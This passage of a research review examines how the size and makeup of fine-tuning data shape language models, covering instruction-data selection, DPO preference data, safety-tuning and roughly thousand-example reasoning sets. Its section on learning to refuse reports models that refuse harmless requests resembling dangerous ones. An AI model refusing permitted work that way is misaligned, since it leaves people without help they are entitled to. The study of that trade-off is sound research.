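Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. They first used Anthropic's Claude 2 as the filter. Tuning on the roughly 8,000 examples it selected gave better results than tuning on the full set on three of the four test sets, though GPT-4 was still the judge. They also had three people compare the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. The filtered model won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64, about three standard errors from an even split. GPT-4's preferences therefore can't be the whole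 explanation. But people also favor well-presented answers, as the study of ChatGPT imitation found, so their votes don't prove that the filtered model is more accurate.

Judges often favor long answers, which could explain the success of the 1,000 longest examples. Zhao and colleagues used prompts to control answer length in models based on Mistral-7B. The model tuned on the longest examples averaged 184 tokens and the one tuned on all of Alpaca averaged 197, but GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 both preferred the first. In a separate study of the Llama-2 versions, people told to ignore length preferred the longest-examples model in 71% of 425 comparisons. Length also doesn't easily explain the win over LIMA, whose training responses are more than twice as long and whose answers were about the same length.

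These checks concern the length of the answers. They don't show why the long training examples worked, and one possible reason is that 1,000 long responses contain much more text to learn from than 1,000 average ones. A study of a filter needs at least three controls:

- **A random subset of equal size.** *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average of 39.39 on four benchmarks for a random half of its pool and 39.05 for the top 5% according to a selector called MONA. Without a random 5%, it is impossible to tell whether MONA chose well or whether any 5% would have done.
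- **A length-matched subset.** For each selected example, the experimenter draws a random one with a response of about the same length.
- **A judge unrelated to the filter,** preferably alongside a test with right and wrong answers.

Suppose a model tuned on the filtered subset wins 60% of comparisons with a model tuned on the full pool, while models tuned on the length-matched and random subsets win 57% and 50%. Length then accounts for seven of the filter's apparent ten-point gain over random selection.

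### Larger pools

*LESS* (2024) selects examples by their influence on a target task. Tuning on the selected 5% of the data beat tuning on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points and often beat tuning on the full dataset. The selected examples tended to need the same kind of reasoning as the target task, whereas simpler similarity measures mostly picked examples on the same topic.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether selectors still work on much larger pools. They used the 5.8 million unfiltered examples behind Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuning mixture, and a sample of 200,000. The table shows Llama-2-7B's average score on seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, code, reading and chat. In the first two columns, the methods that use sample questions chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each test, while in the last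 column every method chose one set for all seven.

| Selection | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD is a difficulty measure that divides the loss on the answer given the question by the loss on the answer alone. RDS+ measures similarity to sample test questions. The difficulty measures did worse with the larger pool, perhaps because it contains more strange examples with extreme scores. LESS has no results for that pool because computing gradients for all 5.8 million examples would have taken too much compute. Training on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+ matched training on the entire pool.

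IFD's average obscures opposite results on two tests. In the last column's setting, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended answers, while random choice scored 43.2. On SQuAD, a reading test, IFD scored 17.0 and random choice scored 87.9. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) counts wins over a model tuned on the full data and finds that IFD comes closest to the paper's own selector. A researcher who used only that kind of comparison could easily miss IFD's much lower reading score.

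Random selection also did well in other comparisons. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) found that popular selection methods often failed to beat random selection consistently across datasets, subset sizes and benchmarks, and that selecting data could cost more than tuning on all of it. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports that on two pools of millions of examples, nearly every method that scores examples without help from an outside model struggled to beat random selection significantly, but filtering by token length gave steady gains.

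Different selectors' results must converge somewhat as the subset grows, because two selectors that each keep 90% of a pool share most of their examples. *D3* (2025) found that on Alpaca, the stronger selectors' scores first rose with subset size and then fell towards the full-data result. Small subsets therefore give the clearest comparison between selectors.

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) attribute the strong performance of random selection to how well it covers the full data. They grouped the examples in three question-answering datasets into clusters and measured how closely each subset's distribution across the clusters matched that of the full data. Random subsets matched best, and poorer matches were associated with lower accuracy (rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90). But they calculated these correlations across subsets of different sizes, and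 larger subsets would tend to match better and score higher anyway. Choosing one example from each cluster worked about as well as choosing at random.

### Conifer and Dolly

The best selector in Ivison and colleagues' comparison chose examples similar to the test, so its advantage may reflect similarity rather than quality. The same ambiguity affects the instruction-following curves of Raghavendra and colleagues. They tuned Llama-3-8B on a second dataset, Dolly, as well as on Conifer, and tested it on IFEval's explicit requirements. A typical Conifer prompt asks for advice on cold-calling investors and sets eight requirements, including that the answer contain a bulleted list. Thousands of contributors wrote Dolly for the company Databricks, and a typical prompt, "How do I start running?", sets no such requirements.

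The table applies the power law P = a · D^(1/b) to both datasets.

| Tuning data | a | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conifer | 31.06 | 11.90 | 45.7% | 55.5% | 63.5% | +6.0% |
| Dolly | 30.94 | 21.12 | 38.5% | 42.9% | 46.3% | +3.3% |

Each doubling of the examples raises the score by a percentage of its current value. By these fits, the model reaches 48.8% with all 15,000 Dolly examples, and the same score with only about 215 Conifer examples. In the second fit for Conifer, the gain per doubling drops to 5.3%, which is still well above Dolly's.

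Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that performance scales better with higher-quality data. They call Dolly lower in quality because its prompts are very different from IFEval's and contain no constraints. This judges Dolly by its similarity to the test, and someone who wanted an assistant for everyday questions might well rate it higher.

They also compared easy and hard examples within Conifer by taking the first and last turns of its longer dialogues. The hard examples worked better, but later turns have both more constraints and better responses, so this comparison doesn't separate the explanations either. An experimenter could keep the Conifer prompts and vary only how carefully the responses are written. A second test of ordinary questions would also help. If Dolly won on that test, closeness would better explain its poor results on IFEval.

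The Dolly curve rises by only 3 points between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, so a reader could mistake a mismatch for saturation, as with the coding curves of Dong and colleagues.

### Changing who writes the responses

Changing the source of a tuning set changes its length, style, topics and errors together, so the cleanest comparisons keep the prompts and change only who wrote the responses. Chen and colleagues describe one such case, in which GPT-4 answered Alpaca's prompts in place of DaVinci003. LLaMA was better at reasoning and mathematics when tuned on GPT-4's responses than on DaVinci003's. GPT-4's responses may have taught LLaMA something new or only shown it a more effective way to lay out a solution.

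Zhao and colleagues changed the responses less. They had ChatGPT criticize each of their 1,000 longest responses and write a better one with the same content, for example by adding detail or bullet points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate rose from 3.16% to 6.00% for Llama-2-7B and from 7.13% to 11.74% for Mistral-7B, and Llama-2-7B's answers became slightly shorter. These large gains fit the hypothesis well, since the rewrites mostly changed presentation. But the rewriter and the judge again came from the same company, and the added detail may have included new content.

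Human authorship has not shown a clear advantage in these tests. Tuning on LIMA's human-written examples worked less well than tuning on the longest machine-written Alpaca examples and, in Harada and colleagues' tests, was not substantially better than tuning on random examples. But filtering forum answers did help, so these results don't mean that any text from any source will work.

A model's own outputs are especially useful for testing the hypothesis because no other model's knowledge can enter through them. Yuan and colleagues came close to this when they improved LLaMA-7B by tuning it on solutions from tuned versions of itself, though an answer key also helped by removing wrong solutions. To compare sources, an experimenter could have people, a stronger model and the base model answer the same prompts, keep an equal number of correct responses from each, and rewrite them all in one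 style. If tuning on the base model's own responses then worked as well as tuning on the stronger model's, the stronger model would have added little beyond style and a way of finding correct answers.

### Large mixtures in an open recipe

Developers of open models still tune on large mixtures. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, fine-tuned its Tülu 3 models on a mixture of 939,000 examples. Ivison and colleagues gathered the unfiltered datasets from which that mixture was drawn, selected the same number of examples by other methods, and tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on each selection.

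| Selection of 939,000 examples | Average of seven tests | SQuAD | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official mixture | 73.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 |
| Random | 74.6 | 89.7 | 75.6 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 74.7 | 87.4 | 72.4 |
| RDS+, using samples of the tests | 76.1 | 90.2 | 80.2 |
| RDS+, using prompts from Arena Hard | 67.3 | 66.3 | 84.5 |

Random selections did slightly better than the developers' own mixture, but the developers also had aims that these tests don't measure, such as safe refusals. Selecting examples similar to those in Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, gave the best AlpacaEval score but the worst average. The same method had come within half a point of RDS+ with samples of the tests on the Tülu 2 pool, but that success did not carry over to a new pool and base model.

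The number of examples needed also depends on the test. Pandia and colleagues cut the Tülu 3 mixture to 50,000 examples and tuned OLMo 2 7B on subsets of those. BBH is a set of hard reasoning problems, and a HumanEval problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes.

| Tuning set | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random examples | 60.9 | 47.4 | 30.8 |
| 2,500 random examples | 61.2 | 48.8 | 36.5 |
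| 2,500 chosen for coverage | 62.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| 12,500 chosen for coverage | 62.6 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| All 50,000 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

On MMLU and BBH, 2,500 examples did as well as the full set, and even 500 random ones came close. On code, none of the 30 subsets came within 5 points of the full set, although the largest had 12,500 examples. The MMLU result therefore doesn't show that 95% of the mixture was unnecessary. MMLU was also a poor test of the selectors, because all 30 subsets scored between 59.6 and 62.7 on it.

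### When a strong model picks the thousand

Suppose a post-trained chat model picks 1,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and a base model tuned on them becomes a good assistant. The base model still trained on only 1,000 examples, and selection alone can't add much knowledge, since specifying which 1,000 were picked takes about 7,100 bits, less than a kilobyte. The responses can contain far more information, and if a strong model also wrote them, they may demonstrate skills that its developers needed a lot of tuning to produce.

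Because the 1,000 examples were selected, the result shows only that some set of that size is enough, and a typical set might not be. The corollary of the hypothesis requires only that some set be enough, but anyone without the pool and the strong model needs a typical set to be enough. The same applies to LIMA, whose examples were chosen using forum users' votes and the researchers' own judgment.

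The starting model also matters. *H-MSAE* (2026) includes a test of its selector on Qwen3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained. That test is useful to people who adapt finished models, but it can't show how few examples a base model needs. Trying many selectors and reporting the best one on the same test also fits the choice of examples to that test. A claim that 1,000 examples are enough should therefore come with the pool size, the selection method, the number of selections tried, and the scores of models tuned on several random sets of 1,000 examples from the same pool.

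## Varying preference data and safety examples

The tuning sets described so far consist of responses for a model to imitate. Most assistants also go through preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of responses.

### Learning from a pair of responses

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning would simply make the chosen response more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the main method in the studies below, makes it more likely relative to the rejected response. The loss for one pair is

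−log σ(β · [log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r))]).

Here p(c) and p(r) are the model's current probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, and p₀ gives their probabilities before preference tuning. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, for example, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.43 if the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one becomes 1,000 times less likely.

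An older method, PPO, uses the pairs to train a separate reward model that scores responses. The language model then writes its own responses and learns from their scores.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with DPO in a toy experiment. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with a fixed number of bold headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
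|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it used. Training it to prefer three headings to two taught it that more headings are better, and it eventually turned nearly every word into a heading.

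Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the distribution that minimises the DPO loss. It is proportional to

p₀(y) · (w(y)/l(y))^(1/β),

where w(y) and l(y) are the probabilities of response y among the chosen and the rejected responses. This is the reweighting formula that Li and Liu use for post-training in general, with log(w(y)/l(y)) as the reward. If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses and β is 0.1, DPO multiplies its weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In theory, then, preference tuning only reweights what the model can already produce. But the formula treats each response separately, whereas a real network generalises between responses. That is how training on answers with two or three headings could produce answers with eighty.

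### Pairs, prompts, judges and writers

An experimenter can vary at least five properties of preference data:

- the number of pairs;
- the number of distinct prompts, since four responses to one prompt give up to six pairs;
- the judge, which may be a person, a model, forum votes or a fixed rule (*DCRM* (2025) describes datasets that always prefer the response from the stronger model);
- the models that write the responses, which may include the model in training;
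- the gap in quality between the two responses.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to tune the same model, a supervised fine-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, separately on 14 preference datasets. The table shows some of the results. The average score also includes coding and safety.

| Preference data | Pairs | Factual knowledge | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average |
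|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 (forum votes) | 500,000 | 55.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| HH-RLHF (human judges) | 158,530 | 54.7 | 46.0 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer (human judges) | 9,270 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 as judge) | 60,908 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The number of pairs does not predict results well across datasets, since 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer did as well as 158,530 from HH-RLHF, but these datasets also differ in almost every other way. Within UltraFeedback, subsets of about 10,000 pairs averaged at most 58.6, compared with 61.0 for the full set. Some of that difference may come from longer training or more varied prompts. The strength of the models that wrote the responses mattered little, as subsets of 10,000 with responses from strong, middling and weak models averaged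 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

The Allen Institute's report *Tulu 3* (2024) tests the effect of adding preference pairs separately from that of adding prompts. Its developers kept the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts and formed more pairs from the responses to each, making sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The largest set did about as well on average as the smallest, though scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly. Adding new prompts improved several scores. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that in multitask tuning, adding new tasks kept helping after adding examples of old ones had stopped helping.

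The choice of judge made little difference among strong models. When the Tülu 3 developers had five models judge the same 10,000 prompts and responses, the resulting averages ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. Including responses from the model in training helped. Preference pairs aimed at precise instruction following improved that skill, but pairs aimed at mathematics and code didn't improve performance in those areas. The developers settled on about 271,000 pairs for their 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

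More preference data can also improve the reward model without improving the language model trained with it. Ivison and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback and another of the same size on a mixture of about 260,000 preference pairs. The reward model trained on the mixture scored 79.8 on a test of reward models, compared with 61.0 for the one trained on UltraFeedback. The language model averaged 61.6 when trained with the mixture reward model, slightly below the 62.2 it averaged with the UltraFeedback one.

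### Better responses or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues tested which matters more, the quality of the chosen response or its distance from the rejected one. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning and used about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts. Each prompt had five responses of different quality, as scored by a reward model.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MMLU | GSM8K |
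|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | | 12.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| Fourth best | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 79.3 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 79.0 |

Using the best response instead of the fourth-best as the chosen one raised the win rate by 10.7 points, but it also widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. In a further experiment, the team varied the quality of the chosen responses and the size of the gap separately, holding the other roughly constant. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points, while a wider gap with the same chosen responses added about 1. *AIR* (2025) also controlled the gap and found that training on pairs with high-scoring chosen responses beat training on pairs with low-scoring ones by 9.35 points overall.

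The rejected responses may have added little. When Pan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on only the best responses, the win rate reached 35.8, almost the same as when they trained on pairs of the best and worst responses. A gain from preference data can therefore come mostly from imitating better answers.

Geng and colleagues reached a different conclusion using chosen responses from models weaker than the one being trained. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before further training, 56.1 after imitating the weak responses, and 64.5 after learning to prefer them to even weaker ones.

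They then repeated Tülu 3's preference tuning using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the chosen responses, a 1.5-billion-parameter one to write the rejected responses, and no judge. The result matched the official Tülu 3 model's average on 11 benchmarks, although the official recipe had used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as judge. The team found that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most, provided the chosen responses weren't much worse than those of the model being tuned.

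These results are compatible. A model can improve by imitating the chosen responses if they are better than what it would write, but if they are worse, imitation does harm and only the comparison between chosen and rejected responses is useful. Pan and colleagues also draw their conclusion mainly from chat win rates, while Geng and colleagues rely on broader averages.

Current recipes often control both properties. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Japanese model family, pairs the best-scoring response with the worst. For helpfulness data, it requires a top score above 6 out of 10 and a gap of at least 2, and it drops pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) studies the gap more systematically. It takes seven responses from different points of each prompt's score distribution and trains a separate model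 on each of the 21 possible pairings.

### Nine thousand labels and half a million synthetic examples

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) reports aligning a base model with only 9,000 labelled examples, not counting the data the model generated for itself.

| Labelled data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|
| 5,000 prompts with responses | 100 million prompts, of which training used 500,000 |
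| 4,000 human scores (two responses to each of 2,000 prompts) | 200 sampled responses to each of the 500,000 prompts, with a score for each |
| | 20,000 further judgments to improve the judge |

They first tuned Llama 3 8B on the 5,000 responses and tuned a copy on the 4,000 scores to act as judge. In each of ten further rounds, the tuned models wrote 200 responses to each of 50,000 new prompts, and the judge picked the best response to each. The team then tuned the base model again on all the responses selected so far. The whole process took about five days on 512 GPUs.

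The main recipe imitates the best responses and doesn't use preference pairs. A version with DPO did about as well. Another reward model scored it 8.16 after the sixth round, against 8.20 for imitation.

GPT-4o graded each model's answers to five sets of chat prompts on a 10-point scale. The base model with three solved examples in its prompt averaged 4.00, the model tuned on the 5,000 responses averaged 7.94, and the final model averaged 8.22. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Yasunaga and colleagues say was trained with millions of human annotations, averaged 8.25. The final model and Meta's started from the same base model, so comparing them is fairer than comparing LIMA with GPT-4.

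ALMA is weak evidence that a small tuning set saturates performance, because the final model trained on about 505,000 examples. It is better evidence about where the ability came from, since the labels were the main outside information and the base model and its tuned versions produced the rest. Yasunaga and colleagues conclude that base models already have enough knowledge for alignment. However, they tested only on chat prompts graded by models, and they don't claim to match Llama 3 Instruct on other tasks.

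### Chat scores, accuracy and the source of the gains

Preference data tends to improve chat the most, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the best pairs nearly tripled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate but added only 2.7 points on MMLU and 3.6 on GSM8K. Across all 14 datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, factual knowledge stayed within a point of its starting value, while the best models gained more than 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness.

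Research on selecting preference pairs often uses chat judges to evaluate the results. *Less is More* (2025) compares selection methods by GPT-4's preferences after tuning on 2,000 pairs, and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a judge's scores and win rates. As with filters for instruction data, a selection method that does well on these tests may not improve accuracy.

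Mathematics is a partial exception. With PPO and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Ivison and colleagues raised Tülu 2's GSM8K score from 46% to 58%, and to 62% when the training prompts came from GSM8K. The test prompts included eight solved examples, so the gain probably didn't come only from learning the format. PPO trained the model on its own responses with only scores as feedback, which is close to reinforcement learning on checked answers.

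The same study offers some evidence that the model could already produce the better responses before preference tuning. The team sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the model at that stage and used a reward model to pick one. On tests with longer answers, this raised the average score by 5.8 to 10.3 points, depending on the reward model, without changing the language model's weights.

But the model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which had raised its reasoning score from 37.0 to 47.8. That stage, as well as pretraining, could therefore have contributed to the better responses. The size comparisons in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and *Tulu 3* all start from supervised fine-tuned models. They show how more preference data changes an assistant but reveal little about which stage produced its abilities. An experimenter could sample a base model and its fine-tuned version many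 times, then tune both on the same series of preference sets.

### Learning to refuse

Refusing harmful requests is the behavior people most often call alignment. Thirteen of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed a full or partial refusal. Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 24 of them (80%), including six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit.

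These numbers are too small to establish a rate, since six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. The study also gives no result for a model tuned without the 13 refusals, so the other 987 examples or pretraining could have produced some of the safe responses.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions and tuned LLaMA and Falcon base models on each mixture. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals. When tuned without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores started to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed, regardless of the number of safety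 examples.

However, more safety examples also made the model refuse harmless requests. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Someone who measured only harmful responses would have missed this and might have concluded that extra safety data had no downside.

Even without safety examples, the model tended to answer safely when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would still argue for the claim when told to. This suggests that it could already recognise some harmful content, and the safety examples may have taught it to apply that judgment. However, the wording of the question could also have prompted it to disagree.

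Preference data can also undo refusals. Tülu 2 scored 91.8 on safety after supervised fine-tuning, but 67.3 after DPO on 20,465 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote between two models' responses. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic responses. The volunteers may also have disliked refusals.

### Obvious cases and unusual ones

A model can learn to refuse obviously harmful requests without learning a reliable rule about harm. Bianchi and colleagues tuned some models on safety examples phrased as questions and others on the same requests phrased as instructions. The models tuned on questions complied more often with malicious instructions. This result and the refusals of harmless requests suggest that the models partly learned to react to wording.

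Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their data had too few safe prompts resembling dangerous ones. An experimenter could test this by keeping the number of refusals fixed and adding more of these safe prompts with helpful answers. If wrongful refusals fell while harmful responses stayed rare, the problem was the mix of examples rather than the number of refusals. The test should also include phrasings and types of harm absent from the tuning set, since Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests and not deliberate attempts to get around the refusals.

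Showing that a model is highly reliable takes many more test prompts than these studies used. If a model responds safely to all of *n* independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is about 3/*n*. A model with a perfect score on 100 prompts could therefore still fail about 3% of the time, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 prompts would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Even that result would apply only to requests like those in the test. LIMA's results on 30 prompts don't support a claim that training on 13 refusals makes a model reliably safe.

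## Training reasoning on about a thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two groups reported that a 32-billion-parameter model became good at competition mathematics after tuning on 1,000 worked solutions or fewer. Competition mathematics should be a hard case for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because even on school mathematics, accuracy kept rising over thousands of tuning examples, and competition problems take many more steps.

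### Longer answers at test time

The solutions in these tuning sets are long chains of thought written by reasoning models. A model tuned on them learns to try an approach, check it and start again before answering. Tuning therefore also makes the model do more computation on each problem, and that alone can raise its score.

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of independent attempts and always detects a wrong answer when it checks one. If tuning teaches it to check its answers and make up to four attempts, its score rises from 30% for a single attempt to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, without any new mathematical knowledge.

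In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) also changed how much their tuned model reasoned without changing its weights. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the end-of-reasoning marker and added the word "Wait". When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry", the model first counted two, then recounted after "Wait" and found three. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off after about six repetitions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops.

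A fair comparison also gives the untuned model extra computation. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem from the untuned model and took the most common one, but the model still scored below the tuned one. Extra computation in this form is therefore not enough to explain the gain. However, this kind of voting can only pick an answer the model already gives often, and it doesn't let the model check its work.

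Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue that a reasoning score measures the whole inference system, including the prompt, sampling method and stopping rule, not just the weights. An experiment on tuning data should therefore report how many tokens each model used alongside its accuracy.

### LIMO's 800 solutions

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, extended LIMA's approach to reasoning. The first version of their model used 817 solutions and the revised version 800. They chose the 800 as follows:

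1. From tens of millions of problems, they dropped those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within four attempts.
2. A stronger reasoning model tried each remaining problem 32 times. They kept the 2,125 problems that it solved one to three times.
3. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, wrote several solutions to each problem.
4. A program scored the solutions. The researchers took the best one for each problem and kept the 800 with the highest scores.

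The program gave 30% of the weight to length, 20% to words such as "check" and "verify", 25% to tentative words such as "perhaps", and 25% to connectives such as "therefore". A high score therefore reflects the style of the reasoning more than its mathematical content.

They then tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 800 solutions for 15 passes and tuned other copies of the model on two much larger public datasets. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's.

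| Tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO, revised version | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% |

The first version had scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH500. The revised paper sampled 4 answers to each problem instead of 16, but kept the old AIME scores for the other models. One of those scores, 50.2%, is impossible with 4 answers to each of 30 problems, because the nearest possible scores are 50.0% and 50.8%. The AIME column therefore mixes two test procedures, but this is a minor flaw because the gaps between the scores are large.

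Leaked test problems can't explain the whole gain. The project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), reports that the first version scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5's release.

Ye and colleagues also varied the size of the tuning set by taking the highest-scoring solutions from their pool of 2,125.

| Examples | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
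| AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| MATH500 | 79.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.8% |

They see an early plateau after 800 examples. The MATH500 results support this, though a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve. On AIME, going from 800 to 2,000 examples added 6.3 points, slightly more than the 5.8 points added by going from 400 to 800. AIME has only 30 problems, so these scores can't establish a plateau or rule one out. The first 400 examples brought most of the gain on both tests, which fits the threshold reading of the hypothesis well.

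### Which features of a solution matter

To test the effect of solution quality, Ye and colleagues took 500 problems with several correct solutions each and sorted the solutions into five levels using the same scoring program. Models tuned on higher-level solutions did better on both AIME and MATH500. The problems were the same at every level, so their difficulty can't explain the result. But length raises a solution's score, and solutions from one teacher may have been more common at some levels.

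A second experiment varied the difficulty of the problems, and DeepSeek R1 wrote all the solutions. Tuning on 500 past AIME problems gave 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than tuning on 500 easy problems. Harder problems also have longer solutions, and the hardest set came from the same competition as the test, so difficulty may not be the cause of the gain.

Du and colleagues tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 50 solutions from the reasoning model QwQ and varied these features more independently. They kept solution lengths similar except when testing the effect of length. The table shows average accuracy on their 256 competition problems.

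| The 50 solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct, one for each of 50 problems | 19.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 21.2% |
| Correct, without the ten most common phrases such as "but wait" | 18.7% |
| Problems that QwQ usually solves | 21.2% |
| Problems that QwQ seldom solves | 19.4% |
| Ten problems with five solutions each | 21.2% |
| About 2,400 tokens on average | 19.7% |
| About 6,000 tokens on average | 23.3% |

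The main finding is that most of these differences are too small to interpret. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so the examples probably don't work by supplying correct mathematics. Removing the phrases hardly mattered, although LIMO's scoring program weights similar words heavily. Length may have helped slightly. The results on difficulty only partly conflict with LIMO's, because even the easier problems here were at competition level, while LIMO's easy set came from the two lowest levels of a school competition dataset.

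Long solutions don't always work, however. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, write solutions in a think-aloud style and kept thousands of correct ones. Tuning on these gave scores of 11.5% to 12.3%, about the same as the larger reference model's 11.7%. Having the same model add self-checks and false starts to the solutions didn't help. These solutions averaged under 1,500 tokens, so length could be part of the reason.

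The solutions written by people brought the model to only about 5%, even though they were long enough, at about 3,000 tokens. The volunteers revised them three times, once reordering the steps to follow the order of discovery, but the result did not improve. Du and colleagues suggest that the different writers' styles were too inconsistent for the model to learn from so few examples. The benefit of the reasoning model's solutions comes from neither their correctness nor a handful of phrases, and it was hard to reproduce by hand.

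### The controls in s1

Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had a Google Gemini reasoning model write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then picked subjects at random and drew questions from each, favoring those with long solutions, until they had 1,000 questions on 50 subjects. A grader model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than correct answers.

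They tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on the selected set, three other sets of 1,000 examples, and the full pool. On AIME 2024, the model scored 50.0% when tuned on the selected set, 36.7% on a random set and 53.3% on the full pool. The table gives 95% intervals for the percentage-point differences between three of the alternatives and the selected set.

| Compared with the selected 1,000 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
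|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen only for variety of subject | −40.0 to −10.0 | −4.0 to +0.2 | −10.1 to +5.1 |
| 1,000 with the longest solutions | −36.7 to 0.0 | −5.0 to −0.2 | −5.1 to +10.1 |
| All 59,000 | −13.3 to +20.0 | −2.6 to +2.2 | −6.6 to +8.6 |

Few studies of small tuning sets include this many controls or report intervals. The comparison with the variety-only set is good evidence that selection mattered on AIME. On the other two tests, most intervals include zero.

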